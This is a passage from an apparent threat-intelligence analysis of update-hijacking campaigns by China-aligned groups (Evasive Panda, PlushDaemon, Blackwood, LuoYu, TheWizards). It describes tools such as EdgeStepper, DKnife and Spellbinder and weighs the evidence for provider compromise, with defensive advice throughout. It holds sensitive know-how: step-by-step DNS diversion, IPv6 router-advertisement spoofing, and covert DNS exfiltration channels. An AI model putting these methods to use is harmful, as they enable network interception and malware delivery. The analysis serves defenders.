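If the main text is right, nobody has publicly tied a specific interception tool to Evasive Panda's work at the provider or shown that the group owned CATCHDNS. The finding that the provider's equipment falsified DNS answers does not depend on either point.

### False answers for dictionary.com

In December 2025, Kaspersky (2025) reported a two-year campaign by Evasive Panda with victims in Türkiye, China and India. Some victims' computers had stayed infected for more than a year.

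The attack began with a loader, a small program that fetches and starts other malware. It posed as an update for SohuVA or another familiar program. Kaspersky could not confirm how the loader reached the victims. The evidence of interception is stronger for the next step, because Kaspersky's records from infected computers show where the loader connected.

The loader requested an image from dictionary.com, but on the victims' networks that name resolved to the attackers' servers. These returned encrypted code disguised as a PNG image, which the loader decrypted and ran. The final payload was MgBot. Dictionary.com does not appear to have been hacked. Using HTTPS on the site would not have prevented the attack, because the attackers wrote the loader to use plain HTTP.

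The loader requested its next stage from dictionary.com, a reputable domain that security programs were unlikely to block. The download worked only on networks where the attackers controlled the DNS answers, so a researcher who ran the loader on an ordinary network would have reached the real dictionary.com and received no malware. Kaspersky never obtained this stage from the attackers' servers, although it captured the one that followed. The loader also carried MgBot's settings in encrypted form, apparently including the addresses of its command servers. The malware encrypted its files on each computer so that only that computer could decrypt them, and researchers could not read a file just by copying it to a laboratory.

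The loader sent the victim's Windows version number with its request. Kaspersky infers that the server examined this number and may have used it to choose between MgBot for Windows and MACMA for Macs. It is plausible that the server examined the number, since different versions of Windows can need different code. But it seems unlikely that the number was used to choose between MgBot and MACMA, because the loader is a Windows program and would not have run on a Mac.

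Kaspersky found that dictionary.com led to different servers controlled by the attackers, depending on the victim's location and internet provider. This variation shows that the attackers were falsifying answers on more than one network, but it doesn't identify the device they used. The varying addresses would not have looked strange, because large websites often give visitors in different places different addresses so that each one reaches a nearby server. Kaspersky considers two explanations: the attackers had put a network implant on equipment at selected providers, or they had compromised the victims' own routers or firewalls. It says that deciding between them would take forensic work at both the providers and the victims.

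Administrators can look for this kind of attack in their DNS logs by checking whether the addresses their network received for well-known websites belong to either the website's owner or a company that hosts its pages. Unencrypted requests to a website that browsers normally reach over HTTPS are another warning sign, particularly if they come from a program other than a browser.

Kaspersky's report on this campaign lists four servers that the attackers used for interception, including the Hong Kong server to which Volexity traced the false answers at the provider in 2023. The two campaigns overlapped in time, both delivered MgBot, and both used false answers for legitimate domain names to fetch later stages of the malware. The two companies may well have seen different parts of one operation. But Kaspersky does not say which victims reached the Hong Kong server or when, so the shared address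 does not show that the victims in its report were customers of the provider Volexity investigated. Kaspersky also does not say whether the attackers kept using the server after Volexity published its address in August 2024, three months before the last activity Kaspersky recorded.

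## Interception from routers, gateways and the local network

The false answers for dictionary.com could well have come from the victims' own routers. China-aligned groups have used customers' routers to hijack updates since at least 2019. That year, ESET found the BlackTech group delivering its Plead malware in Taiwan through the updater of ASUS WebStorage, a cloud storage program. The updater fetched its manifest over plain HTTP and did not check who had written it. ESET inferred that the attackers were working from routers, because most of the affected organisations had routers of the same make, with administration pages open to the internet.

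Researchers have since obtained some of the tools, including CATCHDNS, which they recovered from a firewall. EdgeStepper is built for routers and DKnife for larger Linux gateways, while Spellbinder runs on an ordinary Windows computer.

### EdgeStepper

EdgeStepper belongs to PlushDaemon. In 2024 ESET came across a copy on VirusTotal, a website that runs antivirus scanners on uploaded files, and noticed two of the group's domain names in it. The copy had earlier been on a server that several groups of attackers had probably broken into. EdgeStepper's developers called it dns_cheat_v2 and compiled it for MIPS processors, which are common in routers and rare in computers.

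The attackers first need control of the router. They probably get it through a flaw in the router's software or by logging in with a weak or factory-set administrator password. Once installed, EdgeStepper handles DNS queries like this:

1. A computer behind the router sends a DNS query to its usual resolver.
2. The router hands the query to EdgeStepper instead, because EdgeStepper has added a rule to the router's firewall that diverts all ordinary DNS queries.
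3. EdgeStepper checks that the message is in proper DNS format and forwards it to the attackers' DNS server.
4. The server checks whether the domain has to do with software updates. If it does, the server replies with the address of the hijacking server, which is sometimes the same machine.
5. EdgeStepper passes the reply back to the computer.

For all other domains the server presumably gives correct answers, since otherwise most websites would stop working and somebody would look at the router.

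EdgeStepper keeps the query from reaching the real resolver, so its false answer does not have to arrive before a genuine one, as CATCHDNS's does. It also works on computers that use Google's or Cloudflare's resolver, because the rule diverts DNS queries regardless of their destination. A simpler attack, which Lumen saw the Russian group Forest Blizzard use to intercept logins, only changes the DNS setting that the router gives out. That attack would not affect a computer whose resolver is set on the computer itself.

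The attackers keep the list of targeted domains on their server, not in EdgeStepper, so they can target another program without changing anything on the router. This also means that a researcher who has a copy of EdgeStepper cannot tell from it which programs are targeted. The server also receives every DNS query from the network, so the attackers can see which websites and programs people there use.

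Encrypted DNS avoids the diversion because it does not use the port that EdgeStepper's rule covers. An administrator can test for the diversion by sending a DNS query to an address where no DNS server exists. On a clean network nothing comes back, but EdgeStepper would divert the query and return an answer. Some hotels and internet providers also divert DNS queries, so an answer is a reason to examine the router but does not prove an attack. An owner who finds the implant should reinstall the router's software from the manufacturer's copy, change the administrator password and block access to the administration page from the internet.

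### The two redirected requests of Sogou Pinyin

ESET recorded the traffic of a hijacked update of Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese. The updater looked up the domain of its update server, received the hijacking server's address and requested instructions from that server over HTTP. The server replied with an instruction to download a library, a file of program code, from another Sogou domain. When the updater looked up that domain, EdgeStepper's false answer sent it back to the hijacking server, which delivered LittleDaemon, a small piece of malware.

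Because the download address was on a Sogou domain, even an updater that accepted downloads only from Sogou's domains would have accepted this one.

LittleDaemon does not survive a restart. It checks whether SlowStepper, PlushDaemon's main implant, is already running, and if not, it fetches a downloader called DaemonicLogistics. It can request the downloader from a Sogou domain, a Baidu domain or an IP address. The two domains are genuine, so LittleDaemon relies on EdgeStepper to redirect these requests as well. A request to the IP address involves no DNS query, so EdgeStepper could not divert it. Either the attackers controlled a machine at that address, or another tool on the router intercepted the traffic. ESET thinks EdgeStepper was probably not the only malware on the router, but it has no samples of any other.

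DaemonicLogistics reports the Windows version and the hardware address of the computer's network adapter, which probably serves as an identifier. It treats HTTP status codes, which normally indicate whether a web request succeeded, as commands. During ESET's tests, the server replied with 207, the command to download SlowStepper unless the 360 Total Security antivirus program is running. SlowStepper then arrived in two files whose first bytes imitated a ZIP archive and a GIF image.

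### PlushDaemon's victims

These are the victims whom ESET found PlushDaemon had infected through malicious updates:

| Place | Years | Victims described |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2019 | None |
| Taiwan | 2021, 2024 | None |
| China | 2021–2024 | A university in Beijing; a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer |
| Hong Kong | 2023 | None |
| New Zealand | 2023 | None |
| Cambodia | 2025 | A company in the car industry; a branch of a Japanese manufacturer |

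ESET does not say how many victims were in each place. It has also not reported finding EdgeStepper on any victim's router, so the connection between the implant and these infections is indirect. The best evidence for it is an unused block of settings in EdgeStepper. The block contains a domain name that led to an address from which ESET had seen malicious updates arrive in 2021 and 2022. PlushDaemon therefore very likely used EdgeStepper, or an earlier version, in those years. There is no comparable evidence of which tool the group used in the American case in 2019.

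### DKnife

Cisco Talos found DKnife, a toolkit for intercepting traffic, while looking for DarkNimbus, a spying program for Android and Windows. One program that contacted a DarkNimbus command server was a downloader, and the archive it fetched contained the complete DKnife toolkit. Dates in the files suggest that attackers have used DKnife since at least 2019. Its command servers were still active in January 2026.

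DKnife runs on Linux devices with the type of processor used in ordinary PCs and servers, so it suits a fairly powerful gateway better than a cheap home router. It has seven components:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| dknife.bin | Inspects passing traffic and carries out most of the attacks |
| postapi.bin | Labels the collected data and sends it to the command server |
| sslmm.bin | Decrypts web and mail connections with the attackers' own certificate |
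| mmdown.bin | Downloads malicious Android apps to the gateway |
| yitiji.bin | Creates a false device on the local network that serves the malware |
| remote.bin | Connects the gateway to the attackers' private network |
| dkupdate.bin | Updates the toolkit and restarts components that have stopped |

When a shopping app on a phone behind an infected gateway checks for an update, DKnife matches the request's address against its settings and sends back one of 185 prepared manifests. Others cover news, video, photo editing, taxi, gaming and pornography apps. The manifest gives a download address on the local network, where yitiji.bin has set up a virtual device, and the phone downloads the malicious app from there. Because the file is already on the gateway, a firewall further out would not detect a download from a foreign server. Talos does not explain how the attackers get past Android's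 signature check on replacement apps, but the attackers may rely on the user to accept a separate app.

The attackers' update system has the same weakness they exploit in other software. The component that fetches the Android apps downloads a list of addresses and MD5 digests over plain HTTP, then checks each file against the digest in that list.

DKnife can also replace programs that people download themselves. When an unencrypted request for an installer or an archive matches one of its rules, DKnife replies with an HTTP redirect, which websites normally use when a file has moved, and the browser fetches the attackers' file. A rule can specify the website, the file's address and the browser, and sets a minimum time between attacks on the same victim. Talos worked this out from the code because the rules file was missing from the archive it examined. That archive did contain a malicious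 installer that loads DarkNimbus and ShadowPad, an implant several Chinese groups use.

The ShadowPad files carried code signatures in the name of a software company in Chengdu, China. Talos does not say whether the company knew. An updater that accepts any valid signature would have run these files, so an updater needs to check that the signature was made with the vendor's own key.

DKnife also interferes with antivirus programs. It recognises traffic from 360 Total Security and Tencent's PC-management software by domain names or details in the requests, then breaks the connection with a forged TCP reset packet, which tells a computer to close the connection immediately. An antivirus program that cannot reach its servers may miss new malware. If one antivirus product on an office network repeatedly fails to update while everything else works, the failures are worth investigating.

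To read mail, DKnife impersonates the mail server and presents its own certificate. If the mail program accepts the certificate, DKnife decrypts the connection, copies the username and password, and passes the traffic on. Talos found this attack set up for one large Chinese mail provider. No trusted authority issued the certificate, so a correctly written mail program should refuse it or show a warning. Talos suggests that DarkNimbus may make the device trust the certificate beforehand, but found no evidence of this. Users can help protect themselves by never clicking past such a warning, and administrators can check computers and phones for trusted certificates that nobody in the organisation installed.

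DarkNimbus also relies on DKnife for the address of its command server. The Android version requests a nonexistent page on a Baidu website, and DKnife detects the request and replies with the address. A Windows copy that Talos examined contacts Cloudflare's public DNS address for the same purpose. Analysts had suspected from such requests that DarkNimbus was made for networks whose traffic the attackers controlled, and the discovery of DKnife confirmed this.

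Even when DKnife cannot decrypt any traffic, it can detect when someone uses the encrypted messenger Signal, makes a WeChat call, looks up a train ticket or opens a dating app. In most cases, it needs only the domain the device contacts.

Talos describes DKnife as a tool for routers and other devices at the edge of a network. Two of its features suggest use on networks larger than one office. The operators can keep a watch list of people identified by their PPPoE accounts, which many broadband customers use to log in to their provider. DKnife also tries to log in to a management page at a fixed internal address to fetch the current users and their account names. Both would be useful on a device that serves many broadband customers, in an apartment block or at a provider, but Talos does not say that anyone has found DKnife in such a place.

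Talos names no victims. Its configuration files came from a single command server, so the Chinese apps in the manifests show only whom that server was meant to target. Talos has high confidence that the operators are Chinese, based on the language in the code and settings and the use of ShadowPad.

DKnife adds itself to the programs that Linux runs at startup, so restarting an infected gateway does not remove it. The owner has to reinstall the system and find out how the attackers got in.

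### Spellbinder

TheWizards use Spellbinder after breaking into one computer in an organisation, though ESET does not say how they break in. They copy files onto it that look like part of the AVG antivirus program, and a genuine AVG file loads the malicious code. Spellbinder then uses a feature of IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, to make the infected machine pose as a router.

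On an IPv6 network, the router regularly sends all computers a router advertisement, a short message that announces the router, gives the first half of the addresses used on the network, and can list DNS servers. Each computer generates the second half of its address and starts sending its IPv6 traffic to that router. Nobody has to configure anything, but the computers normally cannot check who sent the message.

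Many offices have set up only the older IPv4, but their Windows computers still have IPv6 switched on and listen for router advertisements. No genuine router sends any, so the first machine that does becomes the IPv6 router for all of them. Engineers at the IETF, which sets internet standards, discussed this problem as early as 2008, and Alec Waters described the attack in detail in 2011.

Spellbinder sends a false router advertisement five times a second. It names the infected machine as the router and lists two DNS servers with addresses belonging to China Telecom. These servers did not answer ESET's queries from the internet, but they do not need to exist, because the other computers send their DNS queries through the infected machine, where Spellbinder reads them. If the domain is on its built-in list of Chinese software and websites, Spellbinder replies with the hijacking server's address.

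After Spellbinder sends a false DNS answer, the infected machine doesn't have to relay the download, because the hijacking server has an ordinary IPv4 address that the victim's computer can reach through the office's real router. Spellbinder prints each false answer on the screen under the title "DNS ATTACK PAYLOAD", apparently for an operator who is watching.

In the 2024 case, the forged QQ manifest led to a downloader, which fetched WizardNet, the group's main implant. The code that loads WizardNet first disables two Windows functions in its own process, one that lets antivirus programs scan code in memory and one that records events. WizardNet can then receive more modules and run them without saving them to disk.

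TheWizards' victims in the Philippines, Cambodia, the United Arab Emirates, mainland China and Hong Kong include individuals and gambling companies, as well as organisations that ESET could not identify. ESET gives no numbers or years for individual countries.

Many office network switches have a setting called RA Guard that blocks false router advertisements. The administrator marks the port connected to the real router, and the switch discards router advertisements that arrive through any other port. An office that does not use IPv6 can set the switch to discard all of them. Wi-Fi access points need a similar filter, because two laptops on the same access point can exchange messages that never reach the switch. Some versions of RA Guard let through advertisements that an attacker has split into fragments, so the setting is worth testing.

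Spellbinder is also fairly easy to spot because the addresses it assigns begin with 2001:db8. That range is reserved for examples in manuals, so no computer on a working network should have an address in it.

### The links to UPSEC

The DarkNimbus malware connects these tools to a company, Sichuan Dianke Network Security Technology, also known as UPSEC. In December 2024 the security company Trend Micro reported that a group it calls Earth Minotaur had used DarkNimbus, mainly against Tibetans and Uyghurs. A month later Intelligence Online, a trade publication about espionage, named UPSEC as the malware's supplier. In April 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also mentioned UPSEC in connection with Trend Micro's research.

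ESET then found that TheWizards' hijacking server was set up to send the same malware, DarkNimbus, to Android phones. It concluded that UPSEC is a "digital quartermaster", or supplier of tools, to TheWizards. ESET has the malicious file, so it is well established that TheWizards had DarkNimbus. The claim that UPSEC supplied it rests mainly on Intelligence Online's report, and TheWizards could have got it from someone else, since groups also share malware with one another. ESET does not say that UPSEC made Spellbinder or WizardNet. It treats TheWizards and Earth Minotaur as separate groups because they have different targets and tools.

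DKnife is more firmly linked to DarkNimbus than to Spellbinder, because DKnife and DarkNimbus each contain code written to work with the other. Cisco Talos found a server that offered WizardNet and had open ports resembling those of known DKnife servers. The download addresses had the same structure and port number as DKnife's. Talos infers "a shared development or operational lineage", which could mean one team of programmers, one team of operators or a common supplier.

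Talos does not mention UPSEC, but the word "dianke" appears in several places in DKnife's code, including a file name and the markers around its startup commands, and the DK in the tool's name may well be short for it. One of the toolkit's certificates gives its location as Chengdu, where the company named in the ShadowPad signatures is also based. Together with DarkNimbus, this makes UPSEC a reasonable suspect as DKnife's developer. The evidence is still circumstantial, because "dianke" is a Chinese word written in Latin letters and could refer to something else, and people who make their own certificates can enter any city. Even if UPSEC did write DKnife, its customers may be the ones using it.

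### LightSpy on routers

In August 2026 several outlets reported that LightSpy, a Chinese spying program first discovered in 2018, now infects routers. Some of the routers have ties to NATO countries, according to SC Media's *Chinese-linked LightSpy spyware expands to over a dozen countries*, which summarises TechCrunch's account of research by the security company Arctic Wolf. A single operator sells LightSpy to governments, companies and militaries. The researchers connected LightSpy to a Chinese contractor after someone used its control panel to place a personal order with his real name and office address. *China-Linked Spyware Spans 117 Servers, Hits Routers* (Ticong, 2026) counts 117 servers in 19 countries and describes the router infections as confirmed.

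There is no sign so far that LightSpy hijacks software updates. SC Media reports that it infects devices through flaws specific to each device type, and that an infected router gives the attackers access to everything else on the network. Antipov (2026), in *Купи шпиона по подписке*, adds that some of LightSpy's servers use infected routers to intercept and forward data. That would be closer to what EdgeStepper and DKnife do, but the article's link for Arctic Wolf's findings leads to a story about North Korean hackers, so this detail needs better support. An attacker who controls a router could add update hijacking later without breaking in again.

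### How the tools compare

| Tool | Position | Access needed | Protocols abused | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeStepper | Router | Control of the router | Unencrypted DNS | Every device behind the router that uses ordinary DNS |
| DKnife | Linux gateway or router | Control of the gateway | Unencrypted DNS and HTTP; encrypted mail if the device accepts a false certificate | Every device whose traffic crosses the gateway, possibly many broadband customers |
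| Spellbinder | Windows computer on the local network | Control of one computer there | IPv6 router advertisements and unencrypted DNS | Windows computers on the same local network that have IPv6 switched on |

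## How Blackwood and LuoYu use intercepted traffic without false DNS answers

EdgeStepper and Spellbinder give a computer the wrong address for an update server. Blackwood's victims apparently got the right address, requested an update from it and still received malware. The group's implant, NSPX30, then also used interception to hide where its commands came from. LuoYu's implant, WinDealer, can send stolen data to addresses it picks at random.

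### A computer that several groups attacked

In 2020 ESET noticed a surge of malicious activity on a computer in China. Evasive Panda, LuoYu and a group that ESET calls LittleBear had all tried to infect it. The computer also held suspicious files that matched none of these groups' tools. Those files led ESET to NSPX30, and in January 2024 ESET published a report on the group behind it.

ESET does not say who owned the computer. Evasive Panda, LuoYu and Blackwood all hijack updates, so they may have shared a means of interception, but they may also just have been interested in the same person.

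ESET found NSPX30 on only a small number of systems. The victims were individuals in China and Japan, a large manufacturing and trading company in China, the Chinese office of a Japanese engineering and manufacturing corporation, and a Chinese speaker connected to the network of a well-known British research university. When Blackwood lost access to systems, it tried to get back in, which suggests it had chosen these victims deliberately.

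### Forged updates from genuine addresses

The malware arrived when Tencent QQ, Sogou Pinyin and WPS Office requested updates over plain HTTP. In one case from October 2021, Tencent's download program fetched it from a Tencent domain. On the victim's computer, that domain resolved to an address in a China Telecom network, but ESET does not say whose server it was. In other cases, the addresses were associated with legitimate software companies' domains. ESET had registered up to millions of connections to some of these addresses and had seen genuine software downloaded from them, which would be very odd for an attacker's hijacking server.

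ESET found no sign of false DNS answers. It suggests that a network implant detects update requests in unencrypted web traffic and replies in the vendor's place with a program, a library or a ZIP archive containing the library. Encrypted DNS would not help against this, but HTTPS or signed updates would.

This is still a hypothesis. Facundo Muñoz, who discovered the group, said that ESET had not yet found the tool that delivers NSPX30 (ESET, 2024). The download records alone would also fit an intruder on the vendors' servers, and ESET faced the same uncertainty about Evasive Panda's QQ infections of 2020 and 2021. NSPX30's behaviour after infection is better evidence of interception, because it sends requests to Baidu, the Chinese search company, that are useless unless somebody intercepts them. Without interception, an intruder would have needed control of Baidu's servers as well as the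 servers behind three other programs.

ESET also does not say whether the attackers forged the update manifests. They would have had to do so for any updater that checks the download against a digest in the manifest.

### How NSPX30 settles in

The forged update is a dropper, a program that unpacks other malware. It starts a genuine component of Rising, a Chinese antivirus program, and that component loads one of the attackers' libraries. An installer then tries to gain administrator rights without triggering the Windows permission prompt. It chooses its method partly by checking for antivirus programs from Rising and Kaspersky. It also tries to stop Windows Defender from submitting samples and sets it to ignore one of the attackers' files.

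The installer registers that file as a Winsock namespace provider, an add-on that Windows loads into any program that uses its networking functions. NSPX30 can therefore run inside many programs at once, and its behavior depends on the program. Inside QQ, it loads plug-ins that steal passwords, contact lists and stored chats and intercept new messages. Inside Skype, it records call audio. Inside antivirus programs from Tencent, 360 and Kingsoft, it tries to add its own files to the program's list of trusted files.

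### Orders and stolen data in traffic to Baidu

Defenders can often extract the address of a command server from an implant and block it. NSPX30 instead contacts Baidu's addresses and depends on the interceptor to pick out its traffic. ESET reconstructed the exchange from the implant's code:

1. The orchestrator, the component that manages the rest of NSPX30, sends an HTTP request to Baidu's website. The request claims to come from Internet Explorer on Windows 98, and the page address it asks for contains information about the infected computer.
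2. The interceptor recognises the old browser name and uses the information in the page address to decide what to send.
3. It returns a file in Baidu's place. Without an interceptor, the request reaches Baidu, which replies that the page does not exist.
4. The orchestrator checks the file, extracts an encrypted backdoor from it, and decrypts and runs the backdoor in memory.

The backdoor can take screenshots, record keystrokes and give the operators a command line on the computer. It fetches more plug-ins from Baidu's website in the same way.

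The backdoor sends stolen data in packets that look like DNS queries for microsoft.com, with the data attached at the end. It sends them to a range of Baidu addresses, using the next address for each packet. Some of the machines at those addresses run DNS services, but the one the first packet is sent to had none when ESET checked. ESET believes the interceptor forwards the packets to the attackers' real server.

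The operators also use these packets to learn where to send commands. The backdoor listens for commands on a port that Windows assigns, so the operators cannot know the port number in advance. It sends stolen data from the same port, so every packet contains the number. Using one port for both may also get commands past a firewall that would block an unexpected connection, because routers and firewalls tend to admit packets that look like replies to something a computer has just sent.

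ESET saw infected computers in Japan and Britain receive the backdoor, so the interception of web requests worked there. ESET thinks the interceptor was probably close to the victims. It did not see the stolen data reach the attackers, and only assumes that this part of the system worked too. The design is practical, since the DKnife toolkit responds to its own implant in a similar way.

However, the operators lose contact with an infected laptop if it moves to a network where they cannot intercept its traffic. Its requests to Baidu then return errors, and the data stolen from it goes to Baidu. A VPN, which sends all of a computer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another network, should have the same effect if the interceptor is between the laptop and the far end of the tunnel. Researchers who run NSPX30 in a laboratory also cannot reach the operators, so they cannot use it to find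 the real command server.

### What a defender would see

A log that records only domain names and addresses would show a computer contacting Tencent, Baidu and what look like DNS servers, which is unremarkable in an office where people use Chinese software. The signs are in the details:

| Activity | What looks normal | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Forged update | A familiar program contacts its vendor's domain at a genuine address | The download uses HTTP, and the file is not the vendor's |
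| Request for the backdoor or a plug-in | A computer contacts Baidu's website | The browser claims to run on Windows 98 |
| Sending stolen data | DNS queries for microsoft.com | The queries carry extra data and go to a series of Baidu addresses instead of the office's resolver |

ESET also lists a fixed identification number among the features that distinguish these DNS queries. Ordinary software varies that number.

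A firewall that allows only the office's own resolver to send DNS queries to the internet would stop many of these packets. It would not stop all of them, because ESET also saw the implant use two ports that have nothing to do with DNS. An administrator should therefore block outgoing UDP traffic that nobody needs. (UDP is the simple protocol that carries most DNS queries.)

If the firewall itself is intercepting traffic, its logs and rules can't be trusted, so administrators would need to record the traffic on the computer or on a separate device placed before the firewall. They can also check the computer's list of Winsock namespace providers for entries they can't explain. The samples ESET analysed used the name "msnsp", but attackers could easily change it.

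### From Project Wood to NSPX30

NSPX30's earliest known ancestor is a small, much older backdoor that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. ESET named it Project Wood after a mutex in its code, a marker that programs use to control access to a shared resource, and based the group's name, Blackwood, on the same mutex name. A later implant, DCM, links Project Wood to NSPX30.

| Implant | ESET's date for the earliest version | First independent report or detection |
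|---|---|---|
| Project Wood | 9 January 2005 | A SANS Institute paper of September 2011 |
| DCM | 2008 | A 2012 report by the Chinese company Jiangmin |
| NSPX30 | 6 June 2018 | ESET's own detection in 2020 |

The 2005 date comes from timestamps that the compiler wrote into the files when it built them. Attackers can change these, so ESET looked for other evidence. The loader contains the backdoor, so it should have been compiled second, and its timestamp is 17 seconds later. The developers had used Microsoft's Visual Studio 6.0, from 1998, and a compression tool that came out in 2003. ESET considers it unlikely that the attackers manipulated all of these details.

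The 2005 date is plausible. The age of the tools shows that the developers could have built Project Wood then, but they could also have used the same tools several years later. The code certainly existed by September 2011, when the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, described an attack in which it was emailed to a political figure from Hong Kong.

ESET says DCM's developers gave it that name in 2008, but does not explain how it knows the year. Tencent's 2016 report on DCM shows that the interception methods are older than NSPX30. DCM reached victims as a fake update and hid stolen data in DNS requests to legitimate servers. Its successor, NSPX30, relies more on interception because it arrives without its backdoor and has to fetch it through the interceptor. ESET last saw DCM in an attack in 2018, the year of the oldest NSPX30 sample.

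ESET dates Blackwood only to 2018, not 2005. The 2018 date matches the compiler timestamp of the oldest NSPX30 sample, but ESET does not describe any further checks on that timestamp. ESET thinks that an unknown number of groups used or developed the Project Wood code over almost two decades. A variant also turned up in a campaign that the German company G DATA described in 2014 and that researchers have since attributed to another group, Gelsemium.

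### WinDealer's random addresses

When a tool from the video service PPTV requested a download over HTTP, LuoYu delivered WinDealer instead. Kaspersky found supporting evidence on Chinese message boards, where people had described malware with the same file name in enough detail to identify it as WinDealer.

The implant searches text files and Word documents, takes screenshots and collects data from QQ, WeChat and Skype. JPCERT/CC found that it also monitors files on USB sticks, on the desktop and in the recycle bin. Most victims are in China. According to AhnLab, a South Korean security company, LuoYu attacks dissidents there. Kaspersky lists foreign diplomatic organisations, academics, and defence, logistics and telecommunications companies as targets.

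A WinDealer sample from 2020 contained no address for a command server. To contact its operators, it picked addresses at random from two China Telecom ranges, one in Tibet and one in Guizhou province. Kaspersky argued that no attacker could plausibly control all 48,000 addresses in these ranges, or even a large share of them.

The ranges are much bigger than that. Kaspersky and JPCERT/CC both give limits that contain 2¹⁷ + 2¹⁸ = 393,216 addresses, which strengthens Kaspersky's argument. If LuoYu had 100 servers spread evenly across the ranges, WinDealer would reach one about once in 3,900 attempts.

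An interceptor on the path solves this problem because it can recognise WinDealer traffic to any address by the same eight bytes at the start of each packet. In the first packet, WinDealer also sends the key for the rest of the conversation. It encrypts this key with a public key so that only the operators can read it. Over UDP, the interceptor can copy the stolen data as it passes. Over TCP, a computer sends no data until the other side has replied, so the interceptor must also send replies that appear to come from the random address.

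JPCERT/CC found that WinDealer uses random addresses only if it has no command server in its settings, and that the operators can add one later by remote command. They could therefore keep control of a laptop after it left the intercepted network, if they added a server before it left.

Another sample contacts a web address that cannot exist, because the dot before "com" is missing, but still expects a five-byte reply in which four bytes are fixed. LuoYu does need a false DNS answer here, since otherwise the computer has nowhere to send its request. JPCERT/CC also saw WinDealer contact this name, and found that the implant saves the result of contacting a "dummy host", presumably the same one, and uses it to set one byte in the header of its packets. Kaspersky could not work out what that byte means. The operators may use it to tell whether the computer is behind one of their interceptors.

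Kaspersky later found a downloader that, much like NSPX30, regularly requests a program from a page that does not normally exist on Baidu's website. Kaspersky took this as confirmation that LuoYu intercepts traffic. But the only link it gives between the downloader and LuoYu is the browser name "BBB", which WinDealer also uses, and Kaspersky calls that link weak. The random addresses are much better evidence of interception.

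WinDealer's connections are also easier to notice than NSPX30's requests to Baidu. They use UDP port 6999 or TCP port 55556, and few office computers have any reason to contact one address after another in Tibet and Guizhou. An administrator can block those ports or set an alert for them, but blocking individual addresses would not help.

LuoYu targets plain HTTP, according to Kaspersky, so removing programs that update over HTTP would close off this way in. Kaspersky is therefore too pessimistic in saying that users can prevent such an infection only by sending their traffic through another network, for example with a VPN, which may be illegal where they live.

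### Reports since 2022

Little new has been published about Blackwood. Malpedia's *NSPX30*, an entry in a public catalogue of malware, lists three publications on the implant, all from January 2024. ESET (2025) still named Blackwood among the groups that break in by hijacking updates, but reported no new victims. The method remains in use. ESET (2026) reported that content injection, MITRE's term for this kind of interception, made up about 13 per cent of the initial access methods used by China-aligned groups from October 2025 to March 2026. The figures do not show which groups used it.

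ESET calls LuoYu SinisterEye and thinks it probably has access to the internet's backbone. From May 2025, ESET saw the group constantly targeting the Chinese offices of a Taiwanese defence aviation company. In August the group began targeting representatives of an American trade organisation in China and the Chinese offices of a Greek government body. The trade organisation had reportedly lobbied for lower US tariffs on several Asian countries. In September ESET found WinDealer on computers of an Ecuadorian government body.

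LuoYu mostly exploits outdated update systems in Chinese software, including Sogou Pinyin, 360 Total Security, the shopping service Taobao and the dictionary program Youdao. But ESET also saw cases in which the group appeared to have replaced other programs while users were downloading them. People at risk should therefore also use HTTPS when they download programs themselves, and check that the installer carries the publisher's signature before opening it.

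## How strong is the evidence that internet providers were compromised?

ESET's view that LuoYu probably has access to the internet backbone is an inference, because nobody has published evidence from the equipment itself. Most claims about attackers inside providers are also inferred from what security software recorded on victims' computers. Investigators worked with the affected provider in only one of these groups' campaigns, the Evasive Panda incident of 2023. In the others, the attackers could instead have been on a customer's router or, in some cases, on the software vendor's servers.

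### Two explanations for the QQ infections

In 2023 ESET considered two explanations for the MgBot infections that had reached QQ users from Tencent's genuine addresses.

One possible explanation was a supply-chain compromise, in which intruders on Tencent's update servers would have had to select their targets, as others had done at BigNox. ESET suspects that the BigNox intruders tampered with the part of the server that answers update requests. The server then gave targeted users the address of the attackers' malware and everyone else the usual address. Only five users in ESET's data received malware in the BigNox attack, so a small number of victims is not evidence of interception.

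The other explanation was that Evasive Panda intercepted the updates, either from hacked routers, as BlackTech had done, or from a provider's backbone. ESET wrote that the group could have got into the backbone "through legal or illegal means". ESET could not prove or rule out either explanation.

Interception still looks somewhat more likely than a breach of Tencent. The malware came from three Tencent addresses in three different networks. Intruders at Tencent would have had to forge the manifest and get their file onto those download servers, perhaps through a central server that copies files to the others. An interceptor would have needed no access to Tencent, but would have had to reach victims in three provinces that are far apart, either through several hacked routers or from one position in a network that serves all three provinces.

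The 2023 incident is much better evidence because Volexity found that the false DNS answers stopped as soon as the provider restarted equipment and took parts of its network offline. It would be quite a coincidence if the attackers had noticed the investigation and withdrawn at that moment. The range of hijacked software also counts against a supply-chain compromise, since the attackers would have had to break into several vendors. However, the device that sent the false answers has not been identified.

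### The China Telecom addresses

IP addresses belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned company and one of the country's largest providers, appear in reports on several groups. ESET noticed that the Chinese QQ victims were on China Telecom's network when they received MgBot. LuoYu's implant, WinDealer, sends data to random addresses in two China Telecom ranges. ESET called the overlap between the two cases a small coincidence.

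The QQ victims' shared use of China Telecom is weak evidence that the provider was compromised, because most of them belonged to one organisation and may have shared a few connections. Suppose a third of Chinese broadband customers use China Telecom. If ten victims had chosen their providers independently, the chance that all ten used China Telecom would be about one in 59,000. If they worked in two offices that each chose one provider, the chance would be one in nine. ESET does not say how many victims there were or how many connections they shared.

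The addresses are more informative about LuoYu. WinDealer sends packets to two China Telecom ranges, which makes sense if the interceptor sits where traffic to those ranges passes, for example inside China Telecom. An interceptor on the victim's own router could pick out the packets whatever their destination, so the developers could then have used addresses anywhere in the world. But they may have chosen these ranges just because they look like ordinary destinations in China.

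An address range alone cannot show where traffic was intercepted. In Blackwood's case, the China Telecom address belonged to the server that a Tencent program contacted for its update, so it doesn't show the location of the device that answered. TheWizards built two China Telecom addresses into Spellbinder, which runs on a hacked computer inside an office and needs no access to a provider.

### Close to the victim or at the provider

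Blackwood's implant, NSPX30, hides its communication in traffic to Baidu and depends on an interceptor to pick it out. ESET argues that this interceptor is probably close to the victims.

The argument rests on anycast, which some of Baidu's addresses appear to use. With anycast, several servers in different parts of the world share one address, and routers send each request to the nearest server in network terms. A request from Tokyo may therefore reach a server in or near Japan, and one from Britain a server in Europe, without crossing a Chinese provider's network. An interceptor inside China could easily have missed such requests, yet the interception worked on victims in both countries.

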